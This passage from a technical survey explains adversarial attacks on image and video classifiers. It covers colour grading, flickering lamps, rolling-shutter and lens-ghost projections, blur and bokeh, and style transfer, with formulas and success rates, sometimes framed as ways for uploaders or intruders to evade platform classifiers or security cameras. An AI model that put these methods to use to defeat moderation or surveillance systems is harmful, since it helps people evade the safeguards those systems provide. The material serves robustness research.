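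Zhao and colleagues also tried choosing AdvCF's weights at random. Even with ten times as many trials, random search was much weaker than following the gradient. Adding segments made random search worse but helped the gradient-based attack. Trial and error works well for two settings but not for dozens, so an attacker who can't compute gradients may do better with a colour grade that has fewer settings.

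Gradients can also guide the simplest colour changes. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* uses them to search for values of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, each a single number within a fixed range. *ALA* (2022) applies a curve to lightness alone.

### Protecting skin, sky and plants

A colour grade applied to the whole picture can suit a wall but make the person in front of it look ill. *ColorFool*, by Shamsabadi and colleagues, avoids this by using a segmentation model to label the regions of the picture, so that it can recolour them separately. Film colourists do something similar when they mask off a face and grade only the background.

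The attack then uses the Lab colour system, which has one channel for lightness, one running from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b). It adds random shifts to a and b and leaves lightness unchanged. It does not recolour people. Plants must stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, can take any colour. Early trials use only a fraction of each shift, and the attack stops at the first altered picture that changes the classifier's label.

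On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, *ColorFool* fooled ResNet50 91.7% of the time. Without its special treatment of people, plants, water and sky, the rate was 94.8%, so that treatment lowered it by only about three percentage points. The reduction could be larger for videos of human actions, where people often fill much of the frame and the attack can't change their colours.

These rules don't guarantee natural colours. When Zhao and colleagues asked people which of two altered pictures they would rather share on social media, people chose AdvCF's over *ColorFool*'s 60.1% of the time. The researchers noticed unrealistic colours on things that *ColorFool* doesn't protect, and visible errors where the segmentation model had misplaced a boundary.

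### Colours borrowed from photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real scenes instead of writing rules for a few kinds of object. They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with every region labelled by people, to build a library of 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of thing. For a new picture, the program finds the regions, picks a distribution at random for each, and mixes these in proportion to each region's area to produce a target colour distribution for the whole picture.

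The program then recolours every pixel by the same rule,

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where μ is the picture's average colour and μ_H is the target's. T is a 3 × 3 matrix that stretches and rotates the picture's range of colours until its spread matches the target's. Although the program looks at regions to choose the target, it ends up with one grade for the whole picture, and a person's skin changes along with everything else.

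The attack needs a surrogate model to choose among the targets. The attack samples 50 targets, keeps the one that most favours a wrong label, and follows the gradient for 15 steps to adjust the nine numbers in T, each by no more than 0.2. That limit keeps the result close to the borrowed colours. The attack repeats this process ten times and keeps the best picture.

The library matters more than the fine-tuning. Without it, pictures made for Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 only 14.2% of the time, but the full library raised this to 47.6%. Across four surrogates and a range of target models, Natural Color Fool had an average transfer success rate of 54.5%. However, Yuan and colleagues count every picture that a model gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway, and the models misclassified an average of about 12% of the unaltered pictures.

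### More settings do not mean better transfer

Yuan and colleagues ran all these attacks except AdvCF on the same 1,000 photographs. The table shows their results for pictures made to fool ResNet-18, tested first on that model and then on VGG-19, which the attacker had not used.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Fooled ResNet-18 | Fooled VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16.1% | 11.4% |
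| SAE | 2 numbers | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| ReColorAdv | About 49,000 numbers | 98.6% | 39.9% |
| ACE | 64 numbers per curve | 99.4% | 26.0% |
| ColorFool | Colour shifts by region | 93.0% | 27.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Choice of colours, then 9 numbers | 92.9% | 72.1% |

ACE did best on the model it was designed to fool but transferred worst to other models, averaging 21.6% over all the surrogates and targets. SAE's two random shifts came second for transfer, with an average of 39.5%. This is probably because ACE penalises large changes and so stops just across one model's decision boundary, whereas a big shift of hue disturbs many models at once. An uploader who knows nothing about a platform's classifier might therefore do better with a strong, crude grade than with a subtle one.

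SAE did worse in a more recent test. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes. They used 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing one clear object that the model labelled correctly. SAE succeeded on 14.2% of them and Natural Color Fool on 92.2%. In 2018, SAE had cut the accuracy of a similarly trained CIFAR-10 model from 87.3% to 8.4%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a classifier may rely more on colour when an image has so little detail. The careful choice of photographs may also have made the 2025 test harder for the attacker. SAE's early results don't show that two random shifts will defeat a robust model on clear, full-sized pictures. Natural Color Fool succeeded far more often, but people rated its pictures the most obviously altered of the six attacks tested.

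### What changes with video

The simplest way to use these methods on video is to apply one grade to every frame. The attacker looks for settings θ such that f(g_θ(x)) ≠ y₀, where x is now the whole clip. A grade that turns a red shirt orange in the first frame does the same in the last, so the colours change over time only where they did in the original footage.

The number of settings doesn't grow with the length of the video, so three 64-segment curves have 192 settings for 16 frames or for 1,600. This makes the search easier, but the same grade has to work for the whole video. A ten-second upload contains 15 complete C3D clips, and the grade has to change their average score enough to mislead the classifier. With still images, the attacker could choose a new grade for each one.

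Attacking each frame separately allows the colour change to be fitted to each frame, but it can make the colours jump. SAE might shift the hue by 0.1 in one frame and 0.6 in the next, turning a red shirt orange and then blue. ACE and ReColorAdv start from the original colours each time and may find similar grades for similar frames, but their objectives don't require it.

Region-based methods can make a video flicker even if the attacker fixes the colours in advance. ColorFool would change the colour of part of a wall whenever the segmentation model mislabelled it. Natural Color Fool weights its target colours by area, so if the camera pans from a field to the sky, the target colours change, and so does the colour of the players' shirts.

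Flicker is also a problem for ordinary recolouring software. *LiteSTAR* (2026), which presents a method of recolouring video for people with colour vision deficiency, describes how the output of models made for single images flickers when they are applied to video, partly because the background changes. Most existing remedies align each frame with its neighbours, which would add computation to an attacker's search that may already need hundreds of trials.

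An attacker could let the colour grade drift gradually. If the hue shift changes by at most 0.002 of a full turn per frame, it can move halfway round the colour wheel in 250 frames. Viewers would see the scene slowly change colour, but it wouldn't flicker.

### Recent work on video and language models

Few studies have tested colour grades directly on video models. The 14 attacks in VCR-Bench, the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, include *StyleFool* but none that searches over a colour grade. This gap would be fairly easy to fill, because the software lets researchers add attacks and applying one grade to a whole clip takes little code.

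Fazlija and colleagues showed colour-attacked pictures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that combines vision and language. They asked it only whether each picture looked modified, so the test didn't measure whether the colours would make it mislabel the object. GPT-4o rated 94.7% of Natural Color Fool's pictures and 89.1% of SAE's as modified, and 95.8% of the unaltered ones as real. A platform couldn't simply block whatever such a model flags, because many innocent uploads have a filter on them, and the researchers had excluded visibly edited photographs from the unaltered set.

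*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its attacks use spotlights instead of edited footage. The proposed defence, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, sharpness, contrast and saturation widely but keeps hue fixed, so that the robot can still follow instructions that identify objects by colour.

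## How can lighting and camera effects mislead a classifier?

A colour grade usually changes every frame in the same way, but the light in a real video varies as clouds pass, lamps flicker and cameras adjust their exposure. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) used changes like these to attack video classifiers in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*.

Pony and colleagues' attack adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and changes the offset from one frame to the next. One frame might get 3 more levels of red and 2 fewer of blue, and the following frame 1 fewer of red and 4 more of green. The version of I3D they tested takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million numbers, but the attacker chooses only three numbers per frame, 270 in all. Each frame gains only a uniform tint, so a detector that looks for adversarial noise in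 single images has little to find. They expect that viewers will sometimes attribute the flicker to the lighting or the camera's sensor.

The attacks that use other camera effects, such as vignetting, blur and lens flare, come from research on still images. Their success rates don't show how well the attacks would work on a video classifier, because it combines many frames and may also use movement.

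### How the flickering attack chooses its colours

The flickering attack is a white-box attack. It follows the model's gradient to minimise

L + λ(β₁·D₁ + β₂·D₂)

where L is a loss that falls to zero once the classifier is wrong by a chosen margin, D₁ is a penalty for strong offsets and D₂ is a penalty for abrupt changes. The weights λ, β₁ and β₂ set how much each penalty counts.

To calculate L, let p be the classifier's confidence in the correct label, q its highest confidence in any other label, and m the lead that the attacker wants the wrong label to have. Then

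g = p − q + m

L = max(0, min(g²/m, g))

Pony and colleagues describe a run with m = 0.05. With that value, g and the loss are both 0.47 in the earlier example, where the confidences are 0.66 for blowing candles and 0.24 for playing flute. If the flute label leads by 0.02, g is 0.03 and the loss is 0.03²/0.05 = 0.018. Once the lead reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and only the penalties matter, so the program makes the flicker fainter while keeping the wrong label just ahead. In the run they describe, the label changed at iteration 40, and the program was still reducing the flicker at iteration 600.

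The two penalties are

D₁ = (1/3T) Σ δₜ²

D₂ = (1/3T) Σ (δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (1/3T) Σ (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²

where T is the number of frames, δₜ is the offset of one colour channel in frame t, and the sums cover every frame and all three channels. D₁ keeps the offsets small. The first part of D₂ discourages differences between neighbouring frames, which people see as flicker, and the second part discourages sudden spikes.

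Pony and colleagues report two simpler measures of the result, both as percentages of the full pixel range. Thickness is the average size of the offsets, and roughness is how much they change on average from one frame to the next. If the red offset alternates between +6 and −6 levels, that channel has a thickness of 6 levels and a roughness of 12. If it stays at +10, the thickness is 10, the roughness is zero, and viewers see a steady reddish tint.

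### A pattern made for one video

Pony and colleagues made separate patterns for hundreds of Kinetics-400 videos that I3D had labelled correctly. All of the altered videos fooled I3D. The patterns had an average thickness of 1.0% (about 2.5 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255) and an average roughness of 0.83%. Another classifier, R(2+1)D, takes only 16 frames, so the attacker has only 48 numbers to adjust. The attack still succeeded on 93.0% of videos, but the average thickness rose to 2.4%.

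A thicker pattern isn't always easier to see. The researchers made two patterns for a juggling clip that was unusually hard to attack, one with only the thickness penalty and one with only the roughness penalty. Both fooled I3D. The first had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%, while the second had a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They found the second less noticeable because its colours changed more gently, even though its offsets were two and a half times as large on average. This was their own judgement of one clip, not the result of a test with viewers.

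### One pattern for every video

An attacker needs to have a video in advance to compute a new pattern for it, so Pony and colleagues also looked for patterns that work on many videos. For each of 100 Kinetics classes, they trained one pattern on the class's training videos and tested it on other videos. These patterns fooled I3D on 90.2% of videos on average, with a thickness of 13.0%.

They then trained a single universal pattern on about 20,000 videos from all 400 classes and tested it on 5,000 new ones. It fooled I3D 93.0% of the time, but its thickness was 15.5%, or about 40 levels. Universal patterns for three other classifiers succeeded 77.1% to 90.3% of the time, with a thickness of about 18%.

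Strong flicker disrupts a classifier even when the pattern isn't designed to do so. To measure how much the design contributes, Pony and colleagues shuffled the universal pattern's offsets across frames and colour channels, which leaves the thickness unchanged. The table shows how often the original and shuffled patterns fooled I3D at increasing limits on the largest offset.

| Largest offset allowed | Shuffled pattern | Optimised pattern |
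|---|---|---|
| 5% (13 levels) | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| 10% (26 levels) | 22.9% | 58.4% |
| 15% (38 levels) | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| 20% (51 levels) | 42.0% | 93.0% |

The optimised pattern was more than twice as effective as a shuffled one at every limit, so the order and colour of the flashes matter a lot. But the shuffled pattern still fooled I3D on two in five videos at the highest limit.

The same comparison weakens the evidence for transfer. A universal pattern made for R(2+1)D fooled a related model, R3D, 74.6% of the time at the 20% limit. A shuffled version of R3D's own pattern fooled it 57.6% of the time, so much of the apparent transfer may come from the strength of the flicker. Both classifiers are 18-layer versions of the same basic network, so the result is little evidence of transfer to a very different model.

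A universal pattern normally has to start at the same moment as the clip, which an attacker can't arrange with a live camera. To remove this requirement, Pony and colleagues shifted the pattern by a random number of frames at each step of training, wrapping the end around to the beginning. The resulting pattern works from any starting point and can repeat indefinitely. It fooled I3D 83.1% of the time, with a thickness of 18.0%.

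### Flickering a real lamp

Pony and colleagues also tried the attack in a real room, using a coloured LED bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. A camera filmed a person at 25 frames per second, and I3D labelled the most recent 90 frames twice a second.

The bulb had to get both brighter and dimmer, so the researchers set its normal brightness to about half the maximum. They also corrected for differences between the bulb's colours and the camera's response, and used smoother patterns because the bulb takes time to change.

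In one version, the researchers computed a pattern for a scene they had recorded beforehand, then played it in a similar scene where the person stood in a different position and wore different clothes. I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing", but only after a delay, because the classifier's 90-frame input spans 3.6 seconds and at first contained mostly unaltered footage.

They also played a universal pattern, which needs no recording of the scene. People could see this pattern, but Pony and colleagues suggest that it could still be useful where no human is watching, or where people notice the flicker but don't suspect an attack.

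The published results of the bulb tests include example videos and a plot of the ironing clip, but no success rate. The 83.1% success rate comes from digital editing and may not carry over to a real room. The digital attack adds the same amount to every pixel, while lamplight brightens a white shirt much more than black trousers and barely affects a distant wall.

### Light that changes faster than people can see

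A lamp can also flicker too quickly for people to notice. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) used such a lamp in *Invisible Perturbations* to attack a still-image classifier through a phone camera.

Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of a picture one after another. If the light changes while the camera is working down the picture, different rows receive different colours and the picture has stripes. Sayles and colleagues modelled the result as

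I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) · g(y)

where I_amb is the picture under the room's ordinary light and I_sig is the contribution of the attacker's lamp at full power. The factor g(y) is the lamp's average brightness, in each colour, while the camera exposes row y. The attack optimises the lamp's sequence of brightness levels. It also varies the viewing angle, the colours and the starting point of the sequence during the search, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact photograph.

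The attack made a ResNet-101 image classifier label a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different positions with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. Longer exposures blur the stripes together because each row averages more of the lamp's sequence. The phone took about 10 microseconds to read each row, so an exposure of 1/2000 of a second spans about 50 rows and one of 1/250 spans about 400. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

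That limit could be a serious obstacle for video, because indoor footage at 25 frames per second often has exposures near 1/50 of a second, at which the stripes would largely disappear. Bright surroundings also weaken the attack, and the attacker can't choose just any wrong label. In simulation, the attack made the classifier label a street sign as a park bench 99% of the time, but a rifle as binoculars only 35% of the time.

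Sayles and colleagues call the change invisible because people in the room see steady light, although anyone watching the recording can see the stripes. This matters for security cameras because an intruder may need to avoid alarming people in the building but not expect anyone to review the footage until later.

### Light aimed into the lens

When a bright light shines into a camera, some of it bounces between the glass elements and leaves faint shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. *GhostImage* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2020) found that a projector can put a pattern inside a ghost. The ghost lies on a straight line with the light source and the centre of the picture, so an attacker can work out where to put the projector so that the ghost covers a particular object.

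Automatic exposure helps the attacker. A camera that receives more light reduces its exposure, which darkens the real scene. Man and colleagues modelled the dimming factor as

γ = E / (E + P)

where E is the light reaching the camera from the surroundings and P is the light from the projector. If P is four thirds of E, the level they recommend for reliable attacks, γ is 3/7 and the object keeps only 43% of its original brightness. The attack then optimises a grid of coloured blocks inside the ghost. It can only add light, so the search penalises negative values.

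Man and colleagues tested the attack on physical cameras connected to still-image classifiers. In the laboratory, patterns designed to make the classifier report a traffic sign that wasn't there worked every time at one metre. Outdoors, with the projector about four metres from the camera, attempts to make the classifier label one sign as another succeeded 51% of the time at dusk, 43% at night and never at noon. They also pointed a Ring indoor security camera at six pictures on a monitor, and every pattern they tried changed the labels of all six.

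Some of these attacks add an object to the scene rather than change its style. If the ghost contains a recognisable merge sign, for example, a viewer of the recording might read the sign as the classifier does. A few coloured blocks over a stop sign are closer to ordinary lens flare, as long as people can still read "stop".

The attacker can also put the pattern on the lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a transparent sticker with carefully arranged dots, which appear as blurred spots in the picture. With the sticker on a real camera, an image classifier labelled a keyboard as a computer mouse from most angles and distances. The sticker works on whatever the camera is pointed at, but the attacker has to touch the camera.

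### Vignetting, blur and exposure in software

Software can imitate most optical effects, so an uploader needs no special equipment. But it can also produce effects that no lens would, and these account for much of some attacks' success.

Vignetting gives the clearest comparison. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, multiplied each pixel of a photograph by a darkening factor

V = A · G · T

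A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)²

G = 1 − αR

where R is the pixel's distance from the centre, f is the focal length, α sets the strength of a further darkening towards the edges, and T accounts for the camera's tilt. At a distance of half the focal length, A is 1/1.25² = 0.64, so the pixel loses 36% of its light from this factor alone.

The physically faithful attack adjusts four numbers: the inverse of the focal length, α and two tilt angles. On a set of ImageNet-like photographs, it fooled four image classifiers only 9% to 21% of the time. Tian and colleagues then kept G close to its usual form in the middle of the picture but let it take a separate value at each pixel further out. This raised the success rate to between 97% and 99%. The dark border could now contain an adversarial pattern, so these rates aren't evidence that ordinary vignetting is dangerous. Even the freer version fooled classifiers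 it wasn't designed for 16% to 29% of the time, according to the paper's results table.

Motion blur allows a similar choice. A camera gathers light for as long as the shutter is open, so a moving object leaves a smear. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, start from a sharp photograph and use another network to separate the main object from the background. Their attack, ABBA, slides each of them a short distance in N small steps and blends the resulting pictures:

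x′(p) = k₁·x₁(p) + … + k_N·x_N(p)

Here xᵢ(p) is the colour of pixel p at step i, and the weights k add up to 1. The attack optimises the direction and distance of both movements, along with the weights.

A real shutter weights each moment of the exposure about equally. Suppose a pale ball of brightness 200 covers a pixel in two of five time steps, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 50. With equal weights, the pixel's brightness is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 50 = 110. If an attacker gives the two steps with the ball 70% of the weight, it becomes 155. That value may work better for the attack, but it doesn't match a steady movement during a normal exposure.

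Guo and colleagues report that ABBA fooled image classifiers more often than attacks with added noise, and transferred better. They also designed a version for real cameras, with equal weights and the same movement for object and background, so that moving the camera could produce the blur. They tested it in AirSim, a driving and flight simulator, and in a preliminary trial with a phone. In a video, the blur would also have to match the movement that viewers see from frame to frame, so a runner crossing from left to right shouldn't have a vertical smear.

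Bokeh is the blur of whatever lies outside a lens's range of focus. A point at distance D appears as a small disc with radius

r = (A/2) · (f/D) · |D − P| / (P − f)

where A is now the width of the lens opening, f is the focal length and P is the distance in focus. Take a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm opening, focused at 2 metres. A lamp 4 metres away becomes a disc with a radius of 0.16 mm on the sensor, and one at 2.5 metres a disc of 0.06 mm. An attacker who changes a picture's depth map, which records the distance of each pixel, therefore changes where and how much the picture blurs.

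In *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to add bokeh to sharp photographs, guided by a depth map. Ordinary bokeh lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by about 7 percentage points on average. When the researchers optimised the depth map to cause errors, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 86.4% with ordinary bokeh to 4.6%, and the accuracy of the other three classifiers also fell below 10%.

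Huang and colleagues present the attack as a way to study how real-world depth affects classifiers, but their basic version changes each depth by at most 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that scale covered ten metres evenly, the largest change would be 3 millimetres, which would barely change the blur from a real lens. The attack probably exploits the sensitivity of the network that produces the blur, and a photographer couldn't reproduce it by moving objects a few millimetres.

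Exposure attacks also have to look realistic. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) tests them on photographs of the retina, which a classifier grades for eye disease. Scaling the brightness of each pixel separately gives an attacker plenty of control, but the result isn't as smooth as a real exposure. The method therefore blends several copies of the photograph at different exposures and optimises how much of each copy to use at each point. A later version replaces these blending weights with small filters and transfers better to other models. An exposure change can also alter the meaning of the photograph if it hides a small lesion that a doctor would need to see.

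### Blur and lens attacks on driving systems

Driving systems often combine cameras with radar, which might make up for a bad picture. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They used software to blur or distort the front camera's pictures at preset strengths, without optimising the changes against the models.

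Two of the effects imitate physical attacks. Sound waves can disturb a camera's stabiliser and cause motion blur, and an extra lens in front of the camera can enlarge or shrink part of the view. Average precision measures how well a detector finds and locates objects. The weakest of three levels of vertical motion blur lowered it from 0.363 to 0.290 for a detector called RADIANT. One depth-estimation model's average error rose to 3.5 times its normal value. The strongest lens distortion lowered the precision of another detector, CRN, from 0.473 to 0.366.

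Corrupting the radar data had much less effect. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models rely on detailed camera features and use radar as a supplement. The radar did not prevent large errors when the camera image was poor.

These models locate objects and estimate distances, so they are sensitive to changes that may not matter for classifying an action. A lens that shifts a cyclist's outline can make a detector put its box in the wrong place, while a classifier that only has to recognise cycling could still label the video correctly.

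## How is video style transfer turned into an attack?

A brick wall still has the texture of brick after it is darkened or reddened. Style transfer can change the texture too, by making each frame resemble a chosen style image while people and objects stay in place. People often use it to make footage look like a painting, but an attacker who wants viewers to overlook the change needs a plainer style, and can take one from a frame of someone else's video.

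Researchers first tried such attacks on still images. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) worked with the features that a neural network computes from an image, each of which has a strength at every position. They treated a feature's average strength and spread as style, and its pattern of highs and lows as content. For example, if a feature has strengths of 2, 4 and 6 at three positions, raising the average from 4 to 10 and doubling the spread gives 6, 10 and 14. This changes the style but keeps the highs and lows in the same places.

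The attack uses the classifier's gradient to find feature averages and spreads that cause a mistake. A second network then turns the altered features back into a picture. One altered picture of a spaniel looked natural even though its largest pixel change was 121 levels out of 255, about fifteen times the common limit of 8.

*StyleFool*, by Cao and colleagues, needs only the classifier's top label and confidence, not its gradient. It chooses a style image, restyles the video, and then makes a small change to the pixels. The researchers kept the last two stages separate because restyling a video and attacking a classifier need very different step sizes and numbers of steps.

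### Choosing the style image

A badly chosen style image gives the video strange colours, so the program looks for one whose colours are already close to the video's. It first reduces the video's first frame to three representative colours, or colour themes. It finds the colour channel with the widest range, splits the pixels at the median, and repeats this on each half. The median of each final group is a theme. A large but unimportant background would determine the match if there were too few themes, and the restyled video looked too much like the style image when there were too many.

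The program compares colours inside a cone. It converts each colour's hue H, saturation S and value V into a position:

X = r·V·S·cos H

Y = r·V·S·sin H

Z = h·(1 − V)

where r = 50 is the radius of the cone's base and h = 50√3, or about 86.6, is its height. Black is at the tip, white is at the centre of the base, and the most vivid colours are around the rim. The cone narrows towards black because hue matters less in dark colours. Two nearly black pixels can have opposite hues and still look the same.

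For example, a tan with a hue of 30°, a saturation of 0.5 and a value of 0.8 is at (17.32, 10.00, 17.32) in the cone. A slightly darker tan, with a hue of 40°, a saturation of 0.6 and a value of 0.7, is at (16.09, 13.50, 25.98). The distance between them is √(1.23² + 3.50² + 8.66²), or about 9.4, mostly because of the difference in brightness. No two colours in the cone are more than 100 apart, so these two are a close match.

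For each candidate image, the program measures the distance from each of the video's three themes to each of the image's three. It adds up the nine distances and picks the image with the lowest total. This rule favours images near the middle of the video's range of colours, even over images with the same range. If the video's themes are black, mid-grey and white, an image with the same three themes scores 346, because the total includes the distances between mismatched pairs such as black and white. A plain mid-grey image scores 260, so the program would pick it instead.

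In an untargeted attack, colour alone decides. In a targeted attack, the style image comes from the target class, and the program also checks how strongly the classifier associates the image with that class. It repeats the image to make a motionless clip and submits the clip to the classifier. If the top label is the target, the image's score is the classifier's confidence. Otherwise the score is zero. The program then picks the image with the lowest value of

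Σ d + μ·(1 − score)

where Σ d is the total of the nine colour distances and μ is 10,000. The colour total can't exceed 900, so an advantage of 0.09 in confidence outweighs any difference in colour. In practice, colour can only decide between images that the classifier recognises almost equally well. For C3D on UCF-101, this stage took about 300 queries, or 0.45% of the total.

Using only the first frame makes sense for clips of 16 frames. In a longer video, the scene may change completely, which Cao and colleagues expect could weaken the attack. They suggest taking several style images at regular intervals.

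### Restyling the video

The second stage doesn't use the target classifier at all. The program adjusts the video to minimise a weighted sum of four losses, three for each frame and one for each pair of neighbouring frames:

L = Σ (α·L_content + β·L_style + γ·L_smooth) + λ·Σ L_temporal

The content loss keeps the scene recognisable. It compares the original frame x with the restyled frame z, using features from the image network VGG-19:

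L_content = Σₖ ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(z)‖² / (HₖWₖCₖ)

Here φₖ stands for the network's features at layer k, and Hₖ, Wₖ and Cₖ are that layer's height, width and number of features. Cao and colleagues used a fairly deep layer, which reflects what is in the picture more than the exact value of each pixel, so the colours can change a good deal without a large penalty.

The style loss pulls the frame towards the style image s:

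L_style = Σₖ ‖Gₖ(s) − Gₖ(z)‖² / Cₖ²

G is the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of features. To compute an entry, the program multiplies the two features' strengths at each position and adds up the products. Suppose one feature responds to red and another to stripes, and both have strengths of (1, 1, 0, 0) at four positions. Their entry is 2, because the red parts are also the striped parts. If the stripes were at the other two positions, (0, 0, 1, 1), the entry would be 0. Rearranging the positions in the same way for every feature leaves the table unchanged, so the table records which colours and textures occur together but not where. This is why the program can apply the style of a garden picture to a kitchen scene without drawing a garden in it.

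The smoothness loss adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_smooth = Σ [(z(u, v) − z(u+1, v))² + (z(u, v) − z(u, v+1))²]

where u and v give a pixel's position. It discourages the speckles that style transfer can leave behind. Because it squares the differences, one jump of 20 levels costs 400, while ten steps of 2 levels cost only 40.

The temporal loss discourages flicker:

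L_temporal = O·‖zᵢ₊₁ − W(zᵢ)‖² / (HWC)

W uses an estimate of the movement between frames to shift the pixels of frame i to where they should be in frame i+1. O is a mask that leaves out areas that can't be meaningfully compared, such as part of a wall that a passing player was hiding in frame i. If the restyling turns the player's red shirt orange in one frame and blue in the next, the loss increases. Because the loss compares only neighbouring frames, a slow drift in colour increases it only slightly.

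The content and style losses conflict, and their weights determine how far the video moves towards the style image. Cao and colleagues gave the style loss a weight of 75 in targeted attacks and 50 in untargeted ones. They tuned the weights on 25 UCF-101 videos with C3D, one of the classifiers they later attacked. The restyling took about 21 to 28 minutes.

### The final change to the pixels

Some stylised videos fool the classifier straight away. For the others, the program has to work out which small pixel changes would help, without access to the gradient. It adds a faint pattern of random noise to the clip and queries the classifier, then subtracts the same pattern and queries it again. After doing this with n/2 patterns, it estimates the gradient as

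ĝ = (1/nσ) · Σ δᵢ·[L(x + σδᵢ) − L(x − σδᵢ)]

where δᵢ is a noise pattern, σ is its strength and L is now a loss that measures how far the classifier is from the wrong answer the attacker wants. A pattern that makes a large difference to the loss counts for a lot in the estimate, and one that makes no difference drops out.

Each estimate took 64 queries, or 32 pairs. A clip contains 602,112 numbers, so an estimate from so few queries is rough, and the program needs many estimates. A targeted attack on C3D took an average of 65,066 queries on UCF-101, enough for about a thousand estimates.

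An untargeted attack starts from the stylised video and changes it until the classifier labels it wrongly. It may change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255.

A targeted attack instead starts from the video that supplied the style image. The classifier already gives this video the target label. The program then makes the video more like the stylised one in small steps, keeping the target label as the classifier's top prediction, until the two differ by no more than 0.05. For example, to get a clip of kicking classified as talking, the program would start with a clip of someone talking and gradually turn it into the restyled clip of kicking.

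If the attacker stops earlier, traces of the starting video remain. Cao and colleagues tried a limit of 0.20, which cut the average number of queries from 65,066 to 6,553, but viewers could see one video faintly superimposed on the other. In untargeted attacks, the higher limit had little visible effect because there was no second video to remove.

This last stage does not use the temporal loss, so the added noise can differ from frame to frame. Cao and colleagues say that including the loss might make the result more consistent, but could also take more queries.

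### Is a style a better start than a surrogate?

An attacker could prepare the video differently, by first attacking a surrogate model and then using the result as the starting point for the real target. Cao and colleagues argue that style transfer works better, and their reason lies in the mathematics of the style loss. If s_p is the list of feature strengths at position p of the style image, and z_p is the same for the restyled frame, then

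‖G(s) − G(z)‖² = Σ (s_p·s_q)² + Σ (z_p·z_q)² − 2·Σ (s_p·z_q)²

where each sum covers every pair of positions p and q. Apart from scaling, the right-hand side is a standard measure of the difference between two collections of points, the maximum mean discrepancy. It falls to zero when the positions in the frame resemble those in the style image as much as they resemble each other.

Minimising the style loss shifts the features of the whole frame towards those of the style image. An attack on a surrogate model only has to change that model's prediction, so it can exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate that the target classifier doesn't share. In that case, the attack fails against the target.

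The argument assumes that the target's features are similar to VGG-19's. That is plausible for colour and texture, which most vision networks have to represent in some way. It is less obvious for features that respond to movement, because VGG-19 processes one frame at a time.

To test the idea, Cao and colleagues attacked 100 videos with V-BAD, a norm-bounded attack, using I3D as the surrogate. They then used the resulting videos as starting points for targeted attacks on C3D, with the same final stage as *StyleFool*. These attacks took an average of 130,116 queries for UCF-101 and 75,756 for HMDB-51. Attacks that started from stylised videos took about half as many, 65,066 and 35,232.

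This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching a style. The norm limit allowed V-BAD to make only small changes, while style transfer could change every pixel by any amount. A larger change of any kind might have given the final stage a better starting point. A fairer test would let the surrogate attack change the video as much as the restyling did. Cao and colleagues say they could compare only with norm-bounded attacks because theirs was the first unrestricted attack on video.

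### What the choice of style contributes

Cao and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the style image, using C3D and 25 videos from each dataset. Every attack succeeded, but the number of queries differed between methods. The table gives the averages.

| How the program chose the style | Targeted, UCF-101 | Targeted, HMDB-51 | Untargeted, UCF-101 | Untargeted, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
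| At random | 52,285 | 37,232 | 2,837 | 1,236 |
| Closest colours | 77,642 | 49,227 | 2,228 | 937 |
| Highest target confidence | 55,534 | 43,575 | not tested | not tested |
| Colours and confidence | 44,096 | 31,894 | not tested | not tested |

In targeted attacks, choosing a style with colours closest to the original video's made the change less noticeable but took 48% more queries than a random choice on UCF-101 and 32% more on HMDB-51. Cao and colleagues explain that a style so close to the original hardly changes the classifier's output, which leaves the video far from the target label.

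By the same explanation, close colours should also make untargeted attacks harder, but these attacks took 21% to 24% fewer queries with close colours than with random styles. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

Choosing a style by target confidence, which Cao and colleagues say reduces the number of queries, took fewer queries than choosing by colour but slightly more than choosing at random on both datasets. Only the combination of the two criteria took fewer queries than a random choice, by about 15%.

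A gap of 15% is small for samples of 25 videos, because individual targeted attacks with random styles took from 101 to 191,600 queries on UCF-101. The full method averaged 44,096 queries in this test but 65,066 in the main experiment, which used the same classifier and dataset, so the choice of videos matters at least as much as the choice of style. Style selection has a clearer benefit for how the videos look. Random styles produced odd colours and textures, and choosing styles by confidence alone turned the leaves in one video blue.

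### Restyling one region at a time

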